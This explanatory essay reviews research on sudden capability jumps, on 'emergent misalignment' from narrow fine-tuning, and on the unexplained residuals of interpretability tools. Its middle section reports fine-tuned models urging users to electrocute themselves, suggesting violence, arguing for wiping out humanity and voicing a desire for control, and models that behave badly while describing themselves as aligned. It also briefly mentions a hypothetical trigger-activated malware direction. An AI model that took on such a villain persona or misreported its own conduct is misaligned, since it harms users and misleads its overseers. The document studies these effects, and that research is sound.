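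So the earlier checkpoint could already do nearly everything else the task required. The attention patterns therefore make a difference to whether the model has the ability, and don't merely appear at the same time as it.

The experiment has a weakness, though. A head's pattern depends on what the layers below it have computed, so copying the pattern may bring in the results of changes elsewhere in the network. Copying the pattern may also come close to supplying the answer. In the task with two people, the correct answer was "Mary", and one of the patched heads had learned to put most of its weight on that word.

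### A task with a known answer

Nobody can say exactly which attention patterns a model should learn from ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on an artificial task where they knew the correct pattern.

Each example starts with 16 random bits, which are zeros and ones, and the model has to produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three of the original ones. It is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The same three always determine the same output, but the model has to discover which they are. In symbols, the output is

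y = Ax mod 2

where x is the list of original bits and A is a 16-by-16 table of zeros and ones with three ones in each row.

The calculation is easy if you know which three bits matter, but there are 560 possible sets of three. Finding two of the right bits doesn't help, because the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 without the third.

The training loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped. At each drop, the model learned one more row of A. In one drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, two attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly shifted to the correct bits at the same time. Models trained with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

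To test whether searching for the pattern caused the delay, they biased the heads towards the correct bits by adding a multiple of A to their attention scores. The models then learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant bits for each output, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help but learned the task in under 1,000 with it. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) had already used this kind of intervention on other simple tasks. It also found that models make progress while their performance is still flat, as attention moves towards the right pattern.

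The length of the text matters too. In a second artificial task, each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. This rule was equally simple for rows of any length, but with 512 cells the models had learned nothing after 10,000 training steps. With the same kind of push, they started to improve after about 100 steps, regardless of length.

This account covers much more than the distribution of successes and failures. A model lacks the ability until its heads attend to the right tokens, and we can make it learn sooner by changing the pattern, the length of the text or the number of heads. More heads helped in both artificial tasks, perhaps because each one is another attempt at finding the pattern. That would also help explain why larger models succeed more often, although Baherwani and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. A different type of network,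 MLP-Mixer, learned the task with bits about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the task with rows, so part of the difficulty comes from how transformers work.

### Why the learning is sudden

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) use a very simple model to explain the long wait and the sudden drop. The model receives T tokens, each a list of d numbers, and only the last token matters. It has to learn to attend to that token and what to do with it.

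Let w be how much of the correct calculation the model has learned, and let a be the lead that the relevant token's attention score has over the others. Both start at zero. Near the start of training, they grow at the rates

dw/dt = (1 + a)/(T√d)

da/dt = w/(T√d)

At first a doesn't grow, because a model that can't yet use the relevant token gains nothing by attending to it. Meanwhile w grows slowly, because that token receives only 1/T of the attention. As w increases, attending to the token begins to help, and more attention makes the calculation easier to learn. Each speeds up the other, so performance improves very quickly after a long period with little visible change.

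Doubling the length of the text halves the speed of learning at the start. In simulations, the wait before the sudden improvement was almost exactly proportional to T and to the square root of d. Small real transformers also learned suddenly and took longer with longer texts, though not in the same proportions. Repeating the relevant information shortened the wait. When Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers to recall which of several tokens had been paired with a given one, repetition within the text made them learn up to four times faster.

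These equations contain no randomness. They explain why a run improves suddenly, but not why one run does so thousands of steps before another.

### Why one seed finds the pattern early

The timing is more random for some abilities than for others. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula that uses the batch size and the length of the training texts to predict when induction heads, the pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, will form. Their timing varied little across three seeds. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) also used three seeds, and found that the step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps, but that models always learned easy tasks before hard ones. Three seeds are too few to rule out an occasional late run or failure. Still, it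 seems we can sometimes predict roughly when an ability will appear, even if we can't predict the exact step.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between the Pythia runs to the models' initial weights. But in those runs, the seed also changed the order and grouping of the training data, so we can't tell from the experiment which was responsible.

Other experiments separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) kept the data order fixed and varied only the initial weights of small transformers that learned to sort lists. They all sorted perfectly, but in two different ways, and the initial weights clearly made the difference. Without the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and the rest got almost nothing right. Only the models that needed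 that layer could sort lists longer than those in training.

Knowing that doesn't let us predict which initial weights will lead to which method. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained three-layer models with one head per layer, so that any of three pairs of heads could learn to continue a repeated sequence. In places, a small change in the starting conditions switched which pair learned to do it, and this was not simply the pair with the largest starting weights.

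The answer may not lie in the initial weights alone. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 278 runs that differed only in their pretraining seed. After further training on a task, only 15 of the models did well on unfamiliar data. The researchers then took ten runs and combined the initial weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights. In that experiment, success depended on the combination of initial weights and data order rather than on either alone.

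Pretraining loss was also a poor guide. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 good ones, about what we would expect by chance. *PolyPythias* had somewhat more success with statistics about the weights, which showed that two of its 410-million-parameter runs were going wrong long before their scores fell. But predicting final performance reliably required data from the first 120,000 of 143,000 training steps, so the prediction would save little training.

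When a model trained with a particular random seed learns a pattern early, we can often say only that its initial weights and data order happened to suit each other. This is true, and we can check it by changing either one. But nobody has a good way to tell which combinations will work without training the model.

### From small models to large ones

GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition came in a model with 13 billion weights, more than 30 times as many as the largest model that Baherwani and colleagues studied. They describe their tasks as elementary and call it an open question whether the results hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Zhao and colleagues used somewhat larger models, but reset only the last part of them.

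Abrupt learning during training could plausibly produce sudden jumps in ability as models get larger. If larger models learn attention patterns sooner, and every model trains for the same number of steps, a large model may learn a pattern shortly before training ends while a smaller one does not learn it in time. On a graph of score against size, the ability would seem to appear suddenly at the larger size, although the smaller model might have learned it with more training. The published jumps mostly appear as total computation grows, which combines a model's size with the length of its training, and Zucchet and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two is responsible. Other parts of a network can also learn abruptly, so attention patterns need not be the cause of every jump.

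In the tasks that Zhao and Baherwani studied, success mostly became more reliable as models grew, which suggests that the seed matters less once models are well past the minimum size for an ability. The seed could still matter for harder abilities that the largest models are only beginning to acquire. Few developers could afford to train such a model many times, so they would probably see only one success or one failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in ability are.

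Different jumps may also have different causes. For GPT-3's arithmetic, the best-supported explanation is how the answers were marked, because Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 models themselves. It is harder to say whether luck also played a part, because Wei and colleagues' graph shows only one GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights, and we don't know how many others trained in the same way would have learned to add.

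## Did the name "emergent misalignment" explain anything, and what did?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, usually to teach it one task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a hidden security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity.

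Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers meant it to do. "Emergent" here means that training on a narrow task had a broad effect, which nobody had intended or expected. It doesn't refer to model size.

### The same code, requested for a good reason

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in only 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The results depend heavily on the choice of judge and cut-offs. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored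 one set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

The best clue to the cause came from a control experiment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on a version of the data in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Giordani (2025) explains in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the answers were identical to those in the original data and only the requests differed. The broad misalignment largely disappeared in models trained on this version.

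The insecure code can't be the whole cause, because both sets of models learned to write the same code. The purpose stated in the request made the difference. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, but a good teacher might write the same flaw when asked for an example. The models seem to have learned from what the answers implied about whoever was giving them.

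However, this result may not hold for every model. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on both versions of the data. The models trained on the original version gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the legitimate requests did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the earlier result. Nadaf also measured how strongly the first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers. The original version pushed about 7% harder, so the stated purpose did affect training, but not enough to show in the answers.

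### What the name left open

The name "emergent misalignment" does rule some things out. Nobody had trained the model on hostile answers, and the behaviour differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that their fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but saw no strong effect on a standard jailbreaking test.

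But the name doesn't explain why fine-tuning made the model broadly rather than narrowly misaligned. A model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise unchanged would presumably have fitted the training examples just as well, so the breadth of the misalignment needs explaining.

Giordani proposes that the fine-tuning eroded the model's earlier alignment training rather than teaching it anything new. He compared three versions of a Qwen model: before alignment training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on insecure code. The first and third versions assigned similar probabilities to an answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans, while the aligned version assigned it a much lower probability.

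An experiment at OpenAI counts against the simplest form of this idea, that a lack of safety training is enough to make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment, mostly in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on bad advice. But the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have weakened that instead.

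### Villains in the network

Wang and colleagues found that many kinds of bad training data produce the effect, and that wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance produces it more effectively than insecure code. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. They selected the 1,000 of about 2.1 million features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then tried steering the model with each one, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity while it writes.

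Ten features had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model more likely to imitate a villain, because a villain is more likely to give such answers. The model then answers other questions as a villain would.

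The feature also has some predictive value. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

Wang and colleagues selected the ten features by testing which ones changed misalignment, so we should expect those ten to change it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a fairer test on four smaller models. They chose features whose descriptions suggested villainy, manipulation or sarcasm before steering with any of them. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment. In the three models where they made the comparison, the chosen features produced average misalignment rates of 2% to 5%, compared with 0.2% or less for features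 picked at random from those that had increased most. Steering with the most effective feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning had produced at most 35%.

Other researchers reached a similar conclusion without sparse autoencoders. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and with a very small adjustment to a single table of weights. In one of these simplified cases, Soligo and colleagues subtracted the model's average internal activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them more aligned.

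Nadaf looked for the villain persona before any fine-tuning. He gave the Qwen model the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and found that the differences shared a small set of directions.

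| What Nadaf did with the shared directions | Misaligned answers | Same step with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% | – |
| Removed them throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added them to the original model, with no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | 0% |

This is good evidence that the directions make a difference to the misalignment, at least in this one model. They existed before the fine-tuning, and interfering with them could increase or reduce it. But removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so something else must help sustain it.

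### Why not just bad medical advice?

When Nadaf removed the shared directions during fine-tuning, the model also failed to learn the narrow lesson. The share of its answers that followed the bad advice in the training data fell from 90% to zero, though part of this drop was inevitable because Nadaf measured narrow and broad misalignment with the same alignment score. The experiment helps explain why the model became misaligned rather than staying as it was. It can't explain why the misalignment was broad rather than narrow, because removing the directions prevented both.

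The persona account also doesn't explain why training produced a broad change rather than a narrow one. It explains how a broad change could produce bad medical advice, but a narrow change could have produced it too.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question. According to the summary in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), it argues that training can produce broad misalignment more easily than a failure confined to one subject. This makes sense, because giving bad advice only about medicine requires the same change as giving bad advice about everything, plus a check for whether the question is medical. If all the training examples are medical, training doesn't reward that check.

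This is the right sort of answer because it compares the broad outcome with the narrow one. However, "easier" explains nothing if our only evidence that the broad solution is easier is that training finds it. That would be like saying opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". We need to measure ease separately, for example by comparing how much the weights have to change to learn each solution equally well.

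Some results bear on this indirectly. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning. A reward score carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that the broad solution is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Nadaf tested a version of the idea that this solution is easy to specify because moving the weights towards it hardly affects the model's other work, and found the reverse. The model's loss rose about seven times as steeply along the relevant directions in the weights as along random ones.

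The misalignment may also be less broad than the name suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far the original model's internal activity on each of 822 questions was from its average activity on the fine-tuning examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the network layer with the strongest result, which probably makes the correlation look stronger than it is, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

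So one could have forecast much of the damage before fine-tuning began. Distance is only a predictor, but Li and colleagues also changed the data, rewriting medical advice as computer code with the same content and insecure code as advice. In their experiments, the advice format led to much more misalignment than the code format, with an average difference of about half. The format may have mattered so much because most of their test questions asked for advice or opinions.

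### Is "persona" a new placeholder?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Saying it did this because it has a villainous persona seems to explain no more than Molière's doctors did when they said opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

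We are better off than they were, because "persona" can refer to a particular direction that researchers found inside the network. Researchers can measure this direction without looking at the model's answers, and add or remove it to see how the model's behaviour changes. But the word also suggests a single character with consistent traits, a further claim that several groups have tested.

A model with a consistently misaligned persona might be expected to identify itself as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. They then showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

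| Fine-tuned on | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The last three models behaved badly but identified with the well-behaved system every time. In another test, the insecure-code model had to pick out its own answers from alternatives. It chose its harmless answers 97% of the time and its harmful ones 14% of the time.

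The models in the first row didn't lie about themselves, so the persona account can't explain both results by saying that villains lie. If it allows for both honest and dishonest villains, it predicts neither result. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can change how a model behaves without changing how it describes itself. In a preliminary analysis, they found that separate internal directions tracked behaviour and self-description.

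The direction that Soligo and colleagues found may not be universal either. Li and colleagues extracted such directions from models trained on different data. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the medical one had almost nothing in common with the one from insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model increased them to 15.3%.

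Li and colleagues also argue that a model instructed to be evil behaves differently from a fine-tuned one, because its answers don't become milder as questions get further from the fine-tuning data. This is true on average over four models, but the models varied widely. In one, the answers became milder by about as much as after fine-tuning, and in another they became clearly worse.

Domingues and colleagues tested whether misaligned models misbehave in the same ways. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured changes in eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The usual single score was a good guide to how much a model had changed overall, but left 40.5% of the variance in the detailed profiles unexplained. Deception was especially hard to infer from the score. Wang and colleagues had found similar differences among versions of GPT-4o. Those trained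 on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's pattern matched that of any one feature.

All this suggests that there are several personas, or parts of personas, and that different data strengthen different ones. That view is reasonable, but it becomes empty if we add another persona to explain each new pattern of bad behaviour. We would then only be multiplying faculties, which was Malebranche's complaint. We should name a persona only when we can find it in the network and use it to predict something new.

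Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play any persona well. They had models play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose either 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73% after learning to write insecure code. After fine-tuning on secure code, the figure was 48%, so a good part of the change came from fine-tuning on code, whether secure or insecure.

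### What the features don't explain

If models learn about villains from human writing, training them on more of it should make them act like villains. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features they had found, and many of the results described villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages increased the corresponding feature in 21 of 23 cases, but didn't make the models coherently misaligned. Turning the pages into questions and answers, while keeping the human wording, made little difference.

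They then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same pages. This time up to 10.4% of a model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the new material was based on random pages. Both the subject matter and the form therefore made a difference. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. On this view, practising a villain's answers has a much larger effect than reading about a villain, which has little. They can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference.

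Some of the misalignment may have little to do with a villainous persona. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art and music led to 5.9% misaligned answers, and training on toilet humour led to 4.5%. Perhaps this material also strengthens some disreputable persona, or perhaps any unusual fine-tuning slightly weakens the effects of a model's earlier training.

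It is also unclear how easily the change can be undone. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in GPT-4o with 35 training steps on good examples. At first, Rao and colleagues saw a Qwen model recover even faster and then resist a second attempt to misalign it. They later noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

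The features also don't explain why some models are much more susceptible than others. On Domingues and colleagues' scale, where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, Mistral's Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. The Qwen model has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may not have reached enough of it. Each combination of model and data was also run with only one seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary if the fine-tuning were repeated.

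Domingues and colleagues conclude that it is still not known why narrow fine-tuning has such broad effects. The rival accounts make different predictions, but their supporters have used different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested the accounts against one another.

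## What do interpretability researchers do with the part their account leaves out?

Wang and colleagues found the persona features with a sparse autoencoder, and no sparse autoencoder reproduces a model's internal activity exactly. Researchers can try to shrink the leftover part, study it, or delete it and see whether the model still works. They can also report its size and continue without examining it, which is reasonable only if it contains nothing important.

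### From activity to features and back

When a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them. Researchers call this list an activation. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild it from a small number of features:

1. The encoder gives every feature a score for how strongly the activation matches it.
2. The autoencoder sets most of the scores to zero. Some types keep a fixed number of the highest scores, and others keep every score above a learned threshold.
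3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, which is a list as long as the activation, and adds up the results.

In symbols, the reconstruction of an activation x is

x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is its score, m is the number of features and b is a fixed list that training also adjusts. Training rewards the autoencoder for making x̂ close to x while keeping few features active.

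Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (4, 3, 1), and b is zero. One active feature has direction (1, 0, 0) and a score of 4, and the other has direction (0, 1, 0) and a score of 3. The reconstruction is (4, 3, 0), so the residual is (0, 0, 1).

To grade an autoencoder on many activations, researchers compute the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of |x − x̂|² / average of |x − x̄|²

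Here x̄ is the average activation, and |…|² means the sum of the squares of the numbers in a list. If the residuals have an average squared size of 20 and the activations have an average squared distance of 100 from x̄, the fraction is 0.2, and the autoencoder "explains" 80% of the variance. This is the statistical sense of "explain", in which the crowing of Craver's rooster could explain most of the variance in the time of sunrise without causing it.

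### A rare direction with a large effect

An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still leave out a direction that matters. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and one direction is active in 1 input out of 1,000, always with size 5. That direction adds about 5² × 0.001 = 0.025 to the variance, so an autoencoder that explains 90% of the variance with it would explain 89.975% without it. The difference would be easy to overlook, yet the direction might be what makes the model write malware when the input contains a certain phrase.

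By comparison, a direction that has size 1 on half of all inputs adds 0.25, ten times as much, even if it only records whether the last token was a comma. Training has the same bias because it minimises squared error, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features reduces its error more by using one for commas.

In real models too, the part of a representation with most of the variance can have less influence on the output than the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part consisted of a few directions chosen for their effect on the words the model produces, and it typically contained only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers exchanged this part for the matching part of a second concept, the second concept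 appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they exchanged the remainder, it did so in only 5%. Some difference is expected because the directions were chosen for their influence, but this one is very large.

An account can also include detail that has little effect on the model's behaviour. In another study that Shi and colleagues discuss, the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no effect on its behaviour after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

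One remedy is to put the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation and see how much worse it predicts text. The usual score is the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L_normal) / (L_zero − L_normal)

L_normal is the model's ordinary loss, L_rec is its loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and L_zero is its loss with every number in the activation set to zero. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the score is 95%.

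That score overstates the reconstruction's quality, because setting a whole activation to zero does a lot of damage. Some researchers use the average activation as the baseline. If that gave a loss of 6, the same reconstruction would score 90%. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a more telling comparison, in which an autoencoder with 16 million features raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with only 10% as much computation.

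Loss recovered has the same problem with the rare direction, because it is also an average. If leaving out that direction raised the loss by 2 on the inputs where it is active, the average loss would rise by 0.002. With the zero baseline, the score would fall by 0.025 percentage points, as small a change as before.

### Predicting the residual

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the residual contains as well as its size. "Dark matter" is their term for the variance that autoencoders leave unexplained. They used public autoencoders for models from Google and Meta and collected about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear formulas on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest. The formulas multiply each number in an activation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

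The formulas accounted for 70–95% of the variation in the residual's size, measured as its squared length. They also predicted 15–72% of the residual itself, depending on the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues summarise this range as "about half".

If an autoencoder has no feature for French, the residual for a French sentence will include whatever the activation contains along the French direction. A linear formula can compute that directly from the activation, so the predictable part of the residual may consist largely of features that the autoencoder hasn't learned. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. Some of it may come from the autoencoder itself, for example when a feature's score falls just short of the threshold and the autoencoder wrongly drops it.

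They looked for further differences between the two parts by training a new autoencoder on each. The one for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%, with slightly less interpretable features. That difference is small, and the effect of autoencoder size is better evidence that the two parts differ. In the middle layers, larger autoencoders left less linear error, but the amount of nonlinear error hardly changed if the number of active features stayed the same.

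The nonlinear part still affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Shi and colleagues warn against reading too much into "about half", because it is an average of the percentages predicted for each number in the residual. Suppose a residual has two numbers. One has a variance of 100, of which a formula predicts 10%, and the other has a variance of 1, of which it predicts 90%. The average is 50%, but the formula predicts only about 11% of the total variance. A residual can also be predictable without consisting of features that a person could understand.

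O'Neill and colleagues tested the idea of unlearned features by changing the training data. They trained autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with general-purpose ones for the same Gemma 2 models. The medical autoencoders explained 15–20% more variance and left a smaller residual, more of which was nonlinear. They had features for things like infectious mononucleosis, whereas on medical text the general-purpose ones had features for the articles "a" and "an".

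So at least some of the dark matter was ordinary structure that the general autoencoders lacked the capacity to learn. O'Neill and colleagues go further and conclude that an autoencoder of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Their scores can't show this, because a rare but important medical feature could be missing without noticeably changing any score.

### Nodes that come from nowhere

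To trace how a model reached an answer, researchers have to follow its features through many layers, and what they miss in one layer affects the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) deals with this by including the missing part in the diagram.

Some interpretability researchers use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activation at one layer and uses features to predict what the MLPs, the parts of the network that process each token separately, will output at that layer and later ones. The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the model's likely next tokens, and its edges show how much one node directly contributes to another. They also add an error node at each layer and token for the difference between the MLP's real output and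 the transcoder's prediction.

With the error nodes included, the graph gives exactly the same output as the model. This is not evidence that anyone has understood the model, because the error nodes would make up the difference however bad the features were. The match also holds only for the prompt in question, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, since another prompt would need different errors. Error nodes contribute to other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so Ameisen and colleagues say they "pop out of nowhere". Like the empty boxes that Craver describes, they are visible placeholders.

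Two scores measure how much these error nodes contribute. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that we can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at ByteDance, report both scores for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Layer TopK*.

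| Study and method | Reconstruction error | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, separate transcoder for each layer | – | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer transcoder | 11.5% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, learned thresholds | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, same number of features in every layer | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
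| Zhuo and colleagues, one budget shared by all layers | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Even in the best case, almost 40% of the influence on the answer comes through error nodes. The two studies used different models and prompts, so we can't tell from the table whether the field made progress between them.

In the 2026 study, the method with learned thresholds had the largest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to the method's larger number of active features, which gave it more paths that avoided error nodes. It used 452 features per token, while the others in the table used 360. This is another sign that variance and influence are different.

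Replacement scores are lower than completeness scores because errors accumulate along a path. In the cross-layer graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an average path had 2.3 steps. If 80% of the influence at each step comes from something other than an error node, then about 60% (0.8^2.3) does over the whole path. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the average path had 3.7 steps, and 78% at each step gives about 40% (0.78^3.7). Both results are close to those in the table, so shorter paths seem to account for most of the difference between the two methods.

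Adding features reduces the unexplained variance slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cut it by about 11%. At that rate, getting from 27% down to 10% would take about nine doublings, or 500 times as many features. The middle layers are the hardest to explain. When every layer had the same number of active features, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained.

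The method also fails completely on some prompts, which the averages don't show. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had caused the refusal. This is unfortunate because strange prompts are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

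Some omissions don't appear as error nodes. Attribution graphs take the model's attention patterns as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, but not how the model's induction heads selected that word to copy.

Shi and colleagues find three uses of the term "dark matter": unexplained variance, influence that passes through error nodes, and prompts for which researchers have no satisfying explanation. A figure for one cannot be converted into a figure for another, so we should ask which one a figure refers to. The third kind of figure appears in Anthropic's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers felt they had gained a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

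### Is the residual noise?

Noise is variation that doesn't matter for the question we are asking, so we can test whether a residual is noise by removing it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from the research programme AI Safety Camp, applies this test to subject-verb agreement. After "The girls that the assistants hate", Google's Gemma 2 2B should continue with a plural verb such as "go", not "goes".

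The report's main measure is faithfulness, which researchers normally use to check a proposed circuit, meaning a set of nodes that supposedly does the task:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one. M is the whole model, C is the model with every node outside the circuit held at its average, and ∅ is the model with every node held at its average. If F is 1, the circuit does as well as the whole model, and if F is 0, it does no better than ∅.

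Averaging F over many prompts can be misleading. Suppose the whole model scores 0.6 on a prompt where it is unsure, the averages score 0.5 and the circuit scores 2. Then F is 15, and averaging this prompt with 14 prompts on which the circuit fails completely (F = 0) gives a perfect 1. In the AI Safety Camp project, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83. When the researchers kept only the prompts on which the model was confident, the average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

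To test the residual, the researchers left the features alone and replaced the last word's error nodes with their averages in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness dropped to 0.13, so the residual is not noise for this question.

Still, we can't yet conclude that the left-out part contains information about the subject of the sentence. Removing it may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where almost anything might go wrong. Engels and colleagues mention a similar dispute. Replacing activations with reconstructions harmed a model more than random changes of the same size did, but no more than changes based on the difference between two real activations.

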